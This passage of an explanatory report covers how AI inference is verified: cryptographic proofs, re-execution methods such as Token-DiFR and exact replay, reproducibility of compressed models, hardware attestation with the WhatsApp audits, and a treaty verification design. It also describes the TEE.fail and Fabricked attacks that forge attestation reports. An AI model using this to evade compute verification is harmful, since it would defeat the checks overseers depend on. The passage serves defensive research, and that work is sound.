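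*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares published systems and reports proving times of about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token. Sable takes about 0.023 seconds. The measurements used different models and machines, so they are a poor basis for ranking the systems.

Proving time has fallen quickly. In 2024 the leading system, zkLLM, took just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model. Solberg calculates that Sable takes 40 to 64 times less time per parameter and token than zkLLM. The older proofs were much smaller, however. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and got a 183-kilobyte proof that took 2.4 seconds to check.

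General-purpose compilers remain much more limited than systems built for language models. In *NanoZK*'s experiments, ezkl ran out of memory on a 64-gigabyte machine when the network's layers were more than 512 numbers wide. Even the smallest GPT-2 has wider layers than that. Rounding the weights more coarsely may not speed up proving much. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) tested GPT-2 models and found that text length affected proving time much more than weight precision did.

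Another way to save time is to prove only a sample of a model's layers, as *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) does. Its tests include a single run with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. If a provider falsifies one layer and the verifier picks a quarter of the layers at random, the false layer goes unchecked three times out of four. The verifier would need to check the same provider many times to reach the confidence that one proof of every layer gives.

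## Checking AI inference by running it again

Re-running a model takes far less computation than proving its output cryptographically. The provider does little or no extra work, and the verifier runs the model again on the replies it wants to check. The verifier needs the weights. It also needs to know what an honest provider would have produced, which is hard to determine because the same model and prompt can give different outputs on different runs.

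### Why honest runs differ

The order of additions can change a rounded sum. Suppose a chip keeps three digits, rounds after each addition, and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but a large language model does billions of additions for every token, and a small difference can sometimes change which token scores highest.

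*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, points out that the calculations behind a typical reply don't use atomic add, an instruction that lets a chip's many cores add their results as they finish. The cores' unpredictable finishing times, a common explanation for the varying order, therefore don't account for it in these calculations. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on one graphics chip gives the same result every time, down to the last bit.

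Rerunning the same request can give different results mainly because the batch size varies. A server processes requests from many customers together, and its software divides each sum among the cores differently depending on how many requests there are. The text of the other customers' requests has no effect, but their number changes from moment to moment, and no single customer can see it.

Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with random sampling turned off, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

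The results also depend on the software version and the chip. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that moving from CUDA 11.8 to 12.1, two versions of NVIDIA's programming software, changed a model's internal numbers by 1 to 5%. NVIDIA's A100 and H100 chips also gave different numbers, while the H100 and H200, which share a design for this arithmetic, gave identical ones.

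Programmers can remove the effect of batch size by making the software add numbers in the same order every time. When Thinking Machines did this, all 1,000 answers were identical, but a test that took 26 seconds with the ordinary software took 42 seconds with their improved version. According to Cankaya, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports only a minimal slowdown from similar software for its V4 models. Most providers still use software that doesn't fix the order of addition, so a verifier must either tolerate small differences or reproduce the provider's exact conditions.

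### Token-DiFR: measuring the distance from a reference

Karvonen and colleagues chose tolerance for Token-DiFR (November 2025), a method that relies on how serving software picks tokens. The model scores each possible next token. Many serving programs then add a random number to each score and take the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so anyone who knows the seed can regenerate them. A setting called the temperature controls their size.

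The check has five steps:

1. The provider and the verifier agree on the model, its number format, the sampling settings and the seed.
2. The provider generates the reply as usual and hands over the text.
3. The verifier runs the prompt and the complete reply through its own trusted copy of the model. This produces the scores for every position in one pass, and typically handles three to five times as many tokens per second as writing a reply does.
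4. At each position, the verifier adds the random numbers from the seed and finds the token it would have chosen itself. It then records the gap between that token's total and the total of the provider's token. If the two tokens are the same, the gap is zero.
5. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold set from honest runs.

Suppose the verifier's totals are 5.31 for "Queens" and 5.30 for "New". The verifier would pick "Queens", but a provider whose chip rounds slightly differently might pick "New", which gives a gap of 0.01. If the provider's token had a total of 2.10, the gap would be 3.21, and rounding would rarely explain it. The verifier always continues from the provider's text, so one different token does not invalidate the comparison for the rest of the reply.

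The seed makes the check much stricter because it usually leaves only one acceptable token at each position, or two or three where rounding makes a difference. Without the seed, a verifier can only check whether a reply is plausible for the model, and many replies would be.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. In honest runs, the verifier and the provider usually chose the same token more than 98% of the time. A version with its weights cut to 4 bits still matched the verifier 92 or 93% of the time, so a single token is weak evidence of which version ran. Over 300 tokens, the small differences added up, and the method distinguished the 4-bit version from honest runs almost perfectly.

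The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. Each figure is the chance that a batch of tokens from a faulty run has a larger average gap than a batch from an honest run, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Fault in the provider's set-up | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong random seed | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Weights cut to 4 bits | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
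| Stored attention data cut to 8 bits | 92.2% | 97.9% | 100% |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 55.6% | 62.4% | 76.9% |

The figures cover only faults that the researchers chose.

Karvonen and colleagues also built Activation-DiFR for cases where a verifier has only a few tokens to check. The provider's software compresses the model's internal numbers into a short fingerprint and sends it with the reply, and the verifier measures how far this is from the fingerprint it computed itself. The method detected the 4-bit version from two tokens, without a shared seed, and needed 25 to 75% less data than TOPLOC, an earlier fingerprinting method. However, the provider has to modify its software, and the fingerprint covers only the model's calculation, not the choice of words. The team recommends using both methods when the stakes are high.

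### Which runs count as honest

The weak result for temperature in the table comes from mixing hardware. A threshold has to be loose enough to accept every honest run, so small faults are harder to detect when honest runs vary more. When the provider and the verifier used the same chip and software, Qwen3-30B-A3B's tokens matched about 99.9% of the time, and a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the change in temperature. When the honest runs came from both A100 and H200 chips, the verifier could no longer detect the change reliably. Mixing chips barely affected detection for the two smaller models.

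The choice of serving program made a larger difference. Karvonen and colleagues used vLLM as their reference. Hugging Face's Transformers, another widely used program, agreed with it on only about 95% of Qwen3-30B-A3B's tokens. Most of the gaps were zero, but the rare large ones were about the same size as those from cutting the attention data to 8 bits, which the team counted as a fault. They left the Transformers runs out of the honest set in their main results. Including those runs made the 8-bit fault hard to detect.

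They write that the user has to decide whether to accept such differences. A customer may decide by preference. A regulation or treaty would have to specify the list of acceptable programs, because that list determines who passes.

A small audit in November 2025 shows how this can mislead. The team sent 2,000 prompts to each of five companies serving the open model Llama 3.1 8B, with randomness turned off so that no seed was needed. Groq's replies were close to the 16-bit reference, and Silicon Flow's resembled the 8-bit version it advertised. The replies from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older template for arranging the conversation before the model reads it, which probably explains much of the difference. The scores correctly showed that these companies were not running the same setup as the reference, but they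 did not show that the service was worse.

### Exact replay

Cankaya, by contrast, rejects any tolerance, because it would leave room for undeclared behaviour and he has in mind a government that would exploit any gap. He treats the rounding errors as evidence. If the provider records the conditions of each run, the verifier can reproduce the same errors and check whether the results are identical.

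The provider has to record:

- the exact type of chip
- the exact weights, in the compressed format that the provider actually uses
- how it divides the model among several chips, both for reading prompts and for writing replies
- the versions of all the software, including any custom routines
- the batch size at every step

Only the batch size changes while the server is running, and recording it takes one whole number per step. A server that reads some customers' prompts while writing replies to others also has to record each request's stage and length. The settings for choosing words, such as the temperature, must be recorded too.

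With these conditions fixed, Cankaya's repeated runs were identical in every bit, including on different physical cards of the same type rented from two cloud companies. He did not need to turn on any of the settings that make the software reproducible but slower.

The exceptions involved models with weights stored as whole numbers. Some routines for unpacking these weights use atomic adds, which run in an unpredictable order. Results from a compressed version of Qwen3 8B varied from run to run with one of vLLM's two routines for its format but not with the other. Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Thinking also varied, which Cankaya traced to how the software unpacks its 4-bit weights. His results cover only inference, and training software uses atomic adds more often.

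A verifier with different chips can use an emulator, a program that runs on ordinary processors and reproduces every rounding step of the original chip. Building one took a lot of investigation. For example, NVIDIA's chips calculate exponentials with a built-in approximation, so Cankaya recorded its output for every possible 32-bit input in a 4-gigabyte table.

He tested the emulator on a small model, Qwen3-4B, by comparing the emulator's intermediate results with those of real chips. The feed-forward block, one of the two main parts of each layer, matched exactly on the A100, L40, L40S and H100. The attention block, the more complicated part, matched on all 71 million numbers he compared for a 4,000-token text on the A100. A full pass through the model also matched on that chip. The remaining mismatch was on the H100 with a 100-token text. In that case, NVIDIA's library switched to a proprietary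 routine that the emulator didn't cover, and 37.9% of the numbers in one step differed.

The emulator does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token and include most leading models. Cankaya expects the extension to be straightforward because these models use the same basic operations, and several of them gave identical results when he re-ran them on real chips. The emulator also covers only NVIDIA's chips.

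### Costs and objections

An individual customer can afford to use Token-DiFR, since tokens cost a few dollars per million and checking 10,000 costs a few cents. It also works with existing software, provided the company lets customers set the seed and discloses how tokens are chosen. It was not tested with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up replies in which a small model drafts the text and the large one corrects it.

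Exact replay adds almost no overhead for the provider at run time, but emulation is slow, so a verifier would check only a random sample. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, Cankaya estimates that re-running 3,200 texts of 6,000 tokens a day takes the raw computing power of about 3 server processors. Re-running 32,000 texts of 100,000 tokens a day would take about 275. Imitating the order of the additions would probably multiply both figures by at least ten. A government could easily afford this, but a customer would not find it worth the effort.

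Karvonen and colleagues accept that if everyone used the same chip and software that always added in the same order, a verifier could simply check whether the results match exactly, but they doubt this will happen. Providers use several kinds of chip and write their own routines, and customers want to compare providers whose chips and routines differ. Exact replay also requires providers to disclose how they run their servers, which they may regard as a trade secret.

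An exact check can also fail because of an honest mistake. If an engineer updates a library and forgets to change the record, every later run could fail, just as it would if the provider had lied about its software. Token-DiFR would probably ignore the update, but it would also ignore some real faults of the same size. Exact replay therefore risks rejecting true claims, which is a failure of completeness, while Token-DiFR risks accepting false ones, which is a failure of soundness.

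### Compressed models that the record does not determine

Both methods assume that the verifier has the same weights as the provider. But many people run compressed copies of a model, with the original weights rounded to about 4 bits each. A verifier who has only the original model would have to repeat the compression and produce the same file. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examines whether the published information is enough to do this.

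They took the 200 most downloaded collections of compressed models in the popular GGUF format on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Two contained no weights, which left 198. For each one, they checked a representative file and its accompanying description for four things: the original weights, the version of the compression program, any calibration data, and the program's build environment, such as the compiler and processor type.

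None of the 198 recorded enough to meet this standard. For 148 of them, the original weights and calibration data were available, and they lacked only a record of the program and its environment. Nineteen gave the program's version in their descriptions, but none stated the compiler or processor. The GGUF format has no field for the build environment, so a publisher could fill in every field and still not meet the standard.

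Liu and Tsai were still able to rebuild some of the files. They tried eight, from four models by one publisher who discloses more than most. Using only the descriptions, they reproduced one of the eight. After they supplied two settings that the descriptions left out, seven of the eight matched bit for bit on an ordinary PC processor.

One of the settings determines whether a build of the program rounds after each operation or only at the end when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The program uses these calculations to choose a scaling factor for each small block of weights, so a tiny difference can change the factor and therefore the stored weights. The default differed between the two kinds of processor tested. The other setting is the list of formats for the different parts of the model. The label "Q4_K_M" suggests a single 4-bit format, but the publisher had kept some parts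 at higher precision. For one small model published in 23 formats, using the labels alone reproduced none of the files, but adding the lists reproduced all 23.

Only five of the eight files matched on an Arm processor, the kind in recent Apple computers. Two of the other three differed only in the codes for all-zero blocks, and those codes had the same numerical value. The third file, which had also failed on the PC, came from an older version of the program that adapts itself to the machine it is built on. Liu and Tsai tried six combinations of machine, compiler and settings without finding the right one.

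They could not reproduce the calibration data either, even from the text the publisher had used to calculate it. None of the 186 sets of values matched exactly. The differences were typically about 0.005%, but using the recalculated data changed 141 of the model's 335 parts. A publisher therefore has to release the calibration file itself.

The trial was small and almost entirely limited to one family of models, but the failure is a clear example of a specification error. The publisher and the people trying to repeat the work all followed the same description correctly, but they got different files because the description allowed more than one result. Changing the rounding setting made the files agree across both kinds of processor in nearly every case, with no measurable loss of quality. In September 2026, a proposal to make the new setting the program's default was still waiting for approval.

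A regulation that required a company to serve "the 4-bit version" of an approved model would have the same fault, since that phrase does not identify a single file. If the company gave the verifier its own compressed file, re-execution would work, but the verifier would still need to rebuild the file to confirm that it came from the approved model. A digital signature on the file would show only who published it.

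### Faults at real providers

Providers have unintentionally served faulty models. The bug at Anthropic that Karvonen and colleagues describe was one of three that overlapped in August and early September 2025. According to InfoQ (2025), a software news site, one was a routing error that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Another, a misconfiguration of servers that use Google's chips, corrupted the output of three models for four to nine days. The third, a bug in the compiler for those chips, affected the step that picks out the most likely tokens and disrupted Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

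Customers noticed the problems before Anthropic had an explanation. The bugs produced different symptoms at different rates on different kinds of chip, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company was still adding to the list of affected models on 12 September. Anthropic published a full explanation five days later.

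The software developer Simon Willison (2025) welcomed the detail and quoted the company's statement that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. Outsiders could not check this because Token-DiFR needs the weights, which Anthropic keeps secret. Anthropic could run such a check itself. Karvonen and colleagues tested their method on a similar bug by making the software ignore the model's scores for 1% of tokens and pick at random from the top 2 or the top 32. With Llama 3.1 8B, the method detected both versions quickly. With Qwen3-30B-A3B and mixed hardware, it detected the top-2 version only after the team changed the averaging to give more weight to rare, large gaps, and it then needed 10,000 tokens.

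The low similarity scores of some companies serving Kimi K2 are harder to interpret. Moonshot AI, the model's developer, calculated the scores by comparing each company's tool calls with those of its own reference version. A company could score low because it served a cheaper version of the model, had a bug or used an outdated conversation template. These causes have very different implications for whether the company is honest, and a summary of tool calls isn't enough to distinguish them.

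Re-running the model can also miss the cause of users' complaints. In 2026 people reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the problem to three changes in the products built around the model and found nothing wrong with the inference software. A check of the inference would have correctly passed, because the model was computing the right outputs for the requests it received.

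### When the reference itself is wrong

Token-DiFR measures the distance from a reference, so the reliability of its verdict depends on that reference being correct. If the provider and the verifier both use software with the same bug, the gaps are near zero and the check passes. If Anthropic had tested its service against a copy built with the same faulty compiler, it might well have found no difference. If only the verifier's copy has a bug, an honest provider appears to be cheating.

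Exact replay deliberately reproduces faults. Cankaya's emulator has to copy the chip's behavior exactly, including approximations that differ slightly from the correctly rounded answer. A match therefore shows that the provider ran the software it declared, but that software may still calculate the model incorrectly.

Comparing two independent programs, as researchers did with TLS libraries, would expose some of these bugs. But for certificates, researchers could usually tell from a written standard which library was right. When vLLM and Transformers disagreed on about 5% of one model's tokens, Karvonen and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was the model's design or details of the software. For many models, the closest thing to a standard is the developer's own code, which may also have bugs.

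How much a bug in the reference matters depends on the purpose of the check. A customer wants the model to work as its developer intended, so the bug harms the customer even if everyone reproduces it. A regulator may care more that the public gets the model the safety testers examined. If the testers used a program with a bug, a provider with the same bug is serving what they tested, and a provider that fixes it is serving something slightly different. The regulator would have to say which version of the program counts as the reference and whether a fix requires new tests.

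## Hardware attestation of AI workloads

Customers cannot re-run a closed model because they do not have its weights. With attestation, they can instead check a chip's signed statement about the software the provider's machine loaded.

### How a chip vouches for software

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's administrators should be unable to read or change. In AMD's SEV-SNP, this protected part is a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on a real one. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory. It also keeps a table of the owner of each part of memory, to prevent the host, the software that starts and manages virtual machines, from altering the virtual machine's memory.

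Meta uses SEV-SNP for Private Processing, a service that summarises WhatsApp messages with a language model. WhatsApp encrypts messages between phones, so Meta's servers normally cannot read them, but a server has to read them to summarise them. The phone therefore sends the messages only to a protected virtual machine, after checking that it is talking to one. Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Security and Privacy Assessment*, a review by the security firm NCC Group, explain the process:

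1. The host starts the virtual machine, and a small separate processor inside the AMD chip computes a hash of the software being loaded. This hash is the measurement.
2. The software in the virtual machine generates a new pair of keys for its TLS connections.
3. The small processor writes a report with the measurement and a hash of the new public key, and signs it with a key specific to that chip.
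4. The phone checks the signature using a certificate that AMD issued for the chip's key. It traces the certificate back to AMD's root key, which the app contains.
5. The phone compares the measurement with an expected value, which Cloudflare, a separate company, has signed.
6. The phone checks that the public key in its TLS connection is the one in the report.

Step 6 exposes an impostor who presents a copy of a genuine report, just as the server's signature in ordinary TLS exposes one who presents a copied certificate. The report shows what software is running and on what kind of chip. Unlike a website's certificate, it does not identify the owner, and it does not show where the chip is.

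### Tying the graphics chip to the processor

Most of a language model's computation runs on GPUs, which AMD's measurement does not cover. NVIDIA's H100 has a protected mode in which it isolates the data on the chip, encrypts traffic to and from the CPU, and signs measurements that a verifier can compare with NVIDIA's reference values.

Even if both chips give valid statements, they might be in different machines, so the verifier also has to know that the attested virtual machine sends its data to the attested graphics chip. The software inside the virtual machine can establish this by requesting the graphics chip's statement, checking it, and opening an encrypted channel to that chip before handling any data. A remote party who recognises the software from its measurement can rely on it to have done this. WhatsApp's chain is longer because the phone checks a coordinating virtual machine,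 which checks the virtual machines that run the models.

The chain breaks if the measured software skips its own check. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), an audit by the security firm Trail of Bits, found that Meta's code neither requested nor checked the graphics chips' statements, although the design included this check. The code switched on the protected mode, but that gave no evidence that the connected device was a genuine NVIDIA chip. Meta's virtual machines now check the statements with NVIDIA's software before they start the main service.

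Outsiders cannot fully examine this step because, according to Bakos Lang and colleagues, NVIDIA has not publicly documented how its attestation works, and the checking software ultimately relies on servers that NVIDIA runs.

### The WhatsApp audits

Meta commissioned both reviews before launching the service. Six people from Trail of Bits spent a total of 12 working weeks on theirs in February 2025, with full access to the source code. NCC Group's team spent 115 person-days. Both reviews considered attacks by Meta's own engineers, including people with access to the servers. A regulator checking an AI company would be in a similar position, because the company under suspicion would own the machines.

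Hess and colleagues reported 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. Before the launch, Meta fully fixed six of the eight and partly fixed the other two. Trail of Bits' shorter account, *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (April 2026), attributes the flaws to implementation and deployment, not to the idea of a trusted execution environment, and warns that other teams will probably make the same mistakes.

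#### Data loaded after the measurement

The design assumed that the measurement covered everything that determines how the virtual machine behaves, but it left out two inputs from the host. The first was a settings file that the virtual machine read after the chip had taken the measurement, and one kind of setting could make it load extra code. The second was a set of tables describing the hardware, which the operating system acts on as it starts. An insider who controlled the host could have used either input to reach users' messages, and the phone would still have received a valid report.

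Meta could not easily add the settings to the measurement, because they include details of its internal network that change often. The virtual machine now treats them as untrusted and accepts only a fixed list of settings, with values of at most 50 characters, limited to letters, digits, dots, underscores and dashes. Meta also wrote a new startup program that compares the hardware tables with an expected hash, which is part of the measurement.

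Model files can cause similar problems. Meta originally stored its weights in pickle, a common machine learning format that can contain code that runs when software loads the file. Meta has since switched to software that doesn't accept pickle files.

#### Patch levels taken from the machine's own report

AMD regularly fixes flaws in its chips' firmware, and researchers have extracted secret keys from chips running older versions. The phone therefore required a minimum version, but it read the version number from the report, which the firmware itself writes, so compromised old firmware could have reported a newer number.

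AMD's design guards against this by making the chip's signing key depend on the firmware version and listing that version in the key's certificate, which the firmware cannot change. The phone received the certificate but did not compare its version number with the one the firmware reported. It now compares them for all four components that have version numbers.

#### No proof of freshness

The phone also could not tell whether a report was recent. In published designs for this kind of connection, the client sends a random number and the chip includes it in the signed report, but WhatsApp's version left this out. Anyone who obtained a virtual machine's private key and report could have kept using them on a fake server, without further access to the original machine. The report now includes the random number that the phone sends in the TLS handshake, and the phone checks that it matches.

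Bakos Lang and colleagues found two gaps. The virtual machine made a new key every five minutes, but each key's certificate was valid for a year. Meta cut the validity period to ten minutes. Cloudflare's signed approval of each software version carried a date that nobody checked, so a version with known security holes would have remained acceptable. By April 2025, when NCC Group retested the service, Meta had set a limit of 90 days. Hess and colleagues give a limit of three weeks for virtual machine images.

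Enforcing a time limit requires a trustworthy clock, but the host controls the virtual machine's clock. So when one virtual machine checks another, it uses the later of its own time and the time sent by the user's phone.

#### Images that outsiders could not rebuild

A matching measurement shows that the machine loaded a particular file, but someone still has to check what the file does. Meta planned to publish its virtual machine images so that security researchers could inspect them, but the images contained internally compiled programs that outsiders could not rebuild from source code to confirm that the two matched. Meta's engineers manually compiled the program that starts the virtual machine and kept it in internal storage. Hess and colleagues judged that a single engineer could have added malicious code that even Meta's security staff would probably never discover.

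Meta now builds the images automatically from recorded sources and uses more open-source software. Outsiders still cannot reproduce them, so the auditors counted this issue as only partly fixed. Liu and Tsai had the same problem when they tried to rebuild compressed models from their descriptions. Meta's model weights and prompts are even less open, since only reviewers who sign a confidentiality agreement can see them.

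#### Checks that did not stop anything

Two other checks could fail without consequence. If a server sent no approval from Cloudflare, the checking software printed a message and carried on. Bakos Lang and colleagues point out that a comment in the code had already marked this exception for removal. On the server, the main service did not have to wait for the program that checks the model's weights and other private files against their published hashes, so it could start even if that check had failed. Meta corrected both.

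Tests that use only valid inputs would miss such mistakes, as they would miss Apple's duplicated line. Trail of Bits thinks that tests with malicious inputs and misbehaving components could have caught many of the 28 issues.

### How the two firms rated the same flaws

The two reviews overlapped, but the firms often disagreed about how serious a flaw was.

| Missing check | Hess and colleagues (Trail of Bits) | Bakos Lang and colleagues (NCC Group) | Outcome |
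|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of the settings file | High | Low | Fixed |
| Firmware version against AMD's certificate | High | Low | Fixed |
| Whether the chip belongs to Meta | High | Low | Partly fixed |
| Which service the approved software is for | High | Low | Fixed |
| Age of the approval | Informational | Medium | Fixed |

Part of the difference comes from the rating scales. Trail of Bits rates the severity of a flaw separately from the difficulty of exploiting it, while NCC Group combines the two in one rating. For the firmware version, both firms thought the consequences would be serious and the attack difficult.

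The two firms disagreed about the settings file. NCC Group worried that somebody could change network addresses and port numbers unnoticed, while Trail of Bits realised that the file could make the machine load code. Each firm also listed flaws that the other did not, so anyone relying on a single audit would have missed some. Only Trail of Bits, for example, listed the hardware tables.

Meta left eight of Trail of Bits' findings unfixed, all of low or informational severity. Two of them concern leaks from correctly attested software. In the first, an observer can see the length of an encrypted summary. In the second, the program that splits text into tokens reads memory in a pattern that depends on the text, and the host might be able to observe that pattern. The auditors suggested padding the replies to address the first leak and splitting the text on the phone to address the second. Meta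 considered the first leak minor and said it would follow research on the second.

### TEE.fail and physical access

All these checks assume that the chip keeps its signing key secret. In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues published *TEE.fail*, which describes an attack on the hardware. They placed a device between a server's processor and its memory, recorded the traffic, and used it to work out secret keys. Suppliers of systems that depend on trusted execution environments had often argued that such attacks needed a laboratory and expensive equipment. Earlier research had put the cost at about $170,000, but this device cost less than $1,000.

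On fully patched Intel servers, the researchers obtained a key that let them sign attestation reports for software running without protection. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own, and ran AI workloads outside the protected environment while still passing NVIDIA's check. On AMD's newest server processors, they extracted signing keys from software inside a protected virtual machine. The Hacker News, a security news site, reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack in practice.

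Better checking code would not have caught the forged reports, because they were signed with a genuine key. TEE.fail exploits a gap in the threat model that the vendors acknowledge. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD announced that it planned no countermeasures because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel took the same position on its own products and, according to Chuang and colleagues, indicated that it could not fix the memory encryption of existing processors with an update.

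Intel accepted the weaker encryption to protect more memory. Its earlier version for personal computers had stronger encryption but protected at most 512 megabytes, while the server version protects up to a terabyte. AMD's assumptions about memory are hard to reconcile, as Bakos Lang and colleagues explain. Encrypting the memory makes sense only if an attacker might read the memory chips, but the ownership table protects the data only if the attacker cannot reach those chips.

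#### Why the owner's access matters

Excluding physical attacks is often reasonable for a company that rents a cloud server, because it mainly fears hackers and other tenants, and a large cloud operator would risk its business by tampering with its own machines. When a regulator checks an AI company, however, the company has the machines and may have a reason to deceive. Chuang and colleagues found the same problem in blockchain networks that admit a machine from anywhere if it presents a valid attestation. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), a news article about the attack, quotes a veteran security researcher who was surprised that the vendors exclude physical access "when it's the entire point".

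One remedy is to accept reports only from particular chips in places known to be secure. Hess and colleagues had already recommended this to Meta, because the phone accepted a report from any suitable AMD chip and researchers had extracted keys from some. Meta now publishes the identities of its authorised machines in a log at Cloudflare. When asked about TEE.fail, Meta did not dispute that the attack could extract secrets from AMD's hardware, but said WhatsApp's protections would stop such attackers from impersonating its servers.

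A list of approved chips stops an outsider who has broken a chip bought elsewhere, but it does much less against Meta, which compiles the list and owns the chips on it. Hess and colleagues therefore also proposed physical measures, such as locked enclosures with numbered seals, switches that cut the power and erase the machine's credentials when someone opens the enclosure, and third-party inspections. The verifier would then depend on the inspectors as well as the chip.

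Rival governments would also have to trust a commercial vendor, which was Cankaya's objection. According to Bakos Lang and colleagues, AMD keeps a copy of the secret behind every chip's signing key so that it can issue certificates. A government with access to those secrets could forge reports without opening any machine. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes Fabricked, a 2026 attack that let a malicious cloud host forge AMD's reports using software alone.

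### Honest chips that failed attestation

Attestation can also reject a legitimate machine. NVIDIA repairs some H100-generation chips by permanently switching off a faulty section of their memory. A repaired chip works normally, but the repair changes the physical measurements that attestation checks. Driver versions older than 550.127.05 did not recognise the new values, so attestation failed with a measurement mismatch error.

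In an advisory, NVIDIA said that these failures were not a security vulnerability and recommended the newer driver. It also suggested that customers show the advisory to their security teams to confirm that the failures had a known cause.

The chips had signed accurate measurements, but the set of acceptable values omitted a condition that NVIDIA itself had created. This specification error harmed completeness. The error message does not show whether a chip was repaired or tampered with, so investigators also need repair records. If a WhatsApp server fails attestation, the phone closes the connection and the user gets no summary, but under a treaty the same failure could look like cheating.

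## Combining checks in a system for verifying AI agreements

Rival governments that do not trust a chip maker's signature need another way to check each other's AI computing. The most detailed public proposal is a 2026 working draft by Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The proposal relies on re-running a random sample of the prover's work and comparing results from computers that belong to different parties. Cankaya published the draft to attract criticism, and nobody has built the whole system yet.

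His example rules would require states to report every model, deploy only approved ones, and avoid a list of banned uses. He considers an approved model doing banned work the hardest violation to detect. In that case the weights and software are legitimate, and the breach is visible only in the content of the requests and replies.

### From network traffic to a verdict

The system records all the data entering and leaving each group of a few hundred AI chips but examines very little of it. Network taps on the cables that connect each group to the outside compute a hash of each batch of data and send only the hashes out of the building. The hashes do not reveal the data, but they prevent the prover from substituting other data later. An optical splitter copies each tap's output so that both parties receive the same hashes. The prover recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic,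 which confirms that the tap is not sending out secrets. The prover also stores the traffic and records which hashes belong to which request or file.

At any later time, the verifier can demand a check. This takes place in a closed environment inside the prover's data centre, which may be as small as three server racks:

1. The verifier picks some of the hashes at random and sends its choice in over a one-way link.
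2. The prover supplies the matching traffic and a record of the conditions under which its chips did the work.
3. At least three computers receive this data. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. Each rebuilds the original files from the traffic and checks them against the hashes.
4. Each computer re-runs the claimed computation and compares the results bit for bit.
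5. Each then screens the work against the rules, for example by checking that the model is on the approved list.
6. The computers compare their verdicts, and nothing leaves the environment unless they agree.
7. Both parties receive the verdict. If there is no problem, it may contain only the hashes that passed.

The check can end early in three ways. A prover that cannot produce data matching a hash fails. If the re-run gives a different result, the prover may have misreported its work or something may have malfunctioned. If the three computers' results differ from each other, the parties receive no verdict and have to investigate.

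### Which programs have to be correct

Almost every step depends on code, and a bug would do different damage at each one.

| Step | What the code must do | What a bug could cause |
|---|---|---|
| Hashing | Cover all traffic, in the agreed way | Some work leaves no record, or honest records fail to match |
| Reassembly | Rebuild the original files from the traffic | The computers check something other than what the chips processed |
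| Re-execution | Reproduce the original chips' rounding | An honest run looks false |
| Screening | Recognise banned uses | A violation passes, or harmless work raises an alarm |
| Comparison | Compare every bit of the claim and the result | A false claim passes |
| Release | Send out only the agreed verdict | Secrets leave with the verdict |

Cankaya's main protection is keeping the critical parts very small. The tap consists of circuits that nobody can reprogram. It reads only the addressing information on each packet, without interpreting the contents. It would therefore contain hardly any code of the kind that caused Heartbleed. The closed environment has to do the reassembly, and he accepts that its larger programs offer more to attack.

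Re-running a large model requires fast AI chips with complicated software that nobody can fully verify, so he divides this work too. Each party uses a fast, untrusted machine for the calculation and a small, trusted one to supervise it. The trusted machine passes on the inputs but withholds the prover's claimed result, because a sabotaged fast machine could otherwise return that result without doing the calculation. The trusted machine only needs to do simple jobs, such as comparing bits and checking signatures on programs.

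*Architectural Support for Containment-based Security* (Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) describes TrustGuard, a working example of a small checker that controls what leaves a large computer. A unit called the Sentry sits between an untrusted processor and all of its connections to the outside. The processor runs a program and sends the Sentry its results. The Sentry repeats the arithmetic, uses cryptographic codes to detect tampering with the memory, and holds back any output until everything it depends on has passed these checks.

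The Sentry is simpler than a processor because it does not have to decide what to do next or arrange the work to run fast. Its prototype has 3,543 lines of hardware code, compared with 7,270 for a simple processor and between 15,450 and 22,827 for three faster ones. The designs are in different hardware languages, so line counts are only a rough guide to complexity. In simulations, the Sentry slowed the processor by about 15%.

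The Sentry guarantees that any output comes from the correct execution of an approved program, but the program itself may be faulty. It would have let Heartbleed's replies through, because the processors were running OpenSSL's code exactly as written. Zhang and colleagues exclude side channels and attackers who can physically reach the Sentry. Cankaya doubts that rival states could agree on a single Sentry to trust, so his design doesn't have one.

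### The precedent of warhead inspections

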